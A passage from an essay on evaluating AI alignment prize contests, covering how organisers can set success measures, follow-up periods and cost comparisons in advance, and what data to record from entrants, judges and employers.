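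An organiser can answer the objection by choosing the measure, the follow-up period and the comparison before entries open. For a contest seeking people, she could announce that success means at least two entrants previously unknown to the institute each spend six months in a full-time alignment job within two years, and their employers say the entry led to the interview. For a contest seeking ideas, she could require that two groups unconnected to the winners run new experiments using a winning entry within 18 months.

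The follow-up period has to suit the entrants. Two years is enough for a software engineer who could start next month, but a student might have three years left of a degree. A longer period includes more students who start work after graduating, but it also gives them more time to find jobs for reasons unrelated to the contest and delays the decision about whether to run another.

The comparison should include what the same money would otherwise have bought. For example, $274,000 might have paid for four fellowships or a few months of interviews and paid trials. The organiser should also follow entrants who narrowly missed a prize, and use the same measures as other organisers so that they can pool their results.

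Organisers can game fixed targets. One who has promised two hires may hire two weak entrants to meet the number. Asking someone outside the institute to assess the hires' work after a year would make this harder. The organiser should also report unexpected benefits, but separately, as reasons to aim for them next time.

To fill in the two formulas later, an organiser needs to record:

- **Before opening:** the approaches she already knows, the people she would have interviewed anyway, the jobs or grants available, and the measures of success.
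- **From each entrant:** hours spent, current job and funding, previous work on alignment, how she heard about the contest, how she used AI, and what she would have done with the time otherwise.
- **During judging:** each judge's hours and every entry's score, including the losers', along with which ideas were new to the judges.
- **When someone makes a hire:** whether the employer already knew the person, whether the entry affected the decision, and who would have got the job instead.
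- **At the end of the follow-up period:** the jobs and research of all entrants, including those who left the field, and any work that builds on their entries.

Most of this information is easy to collect during the contest and almost impossible to reconstruct later. If 200 entrants each spent five minutes on a form, they would add about 17 hours to the 4,000 they might already have spent on the contest. Tracing them two years later is more work, and some won't reply, so the organiser should ask entrants at sign-up for permission to contact them later, and budget for the follow-up along with the prizes.
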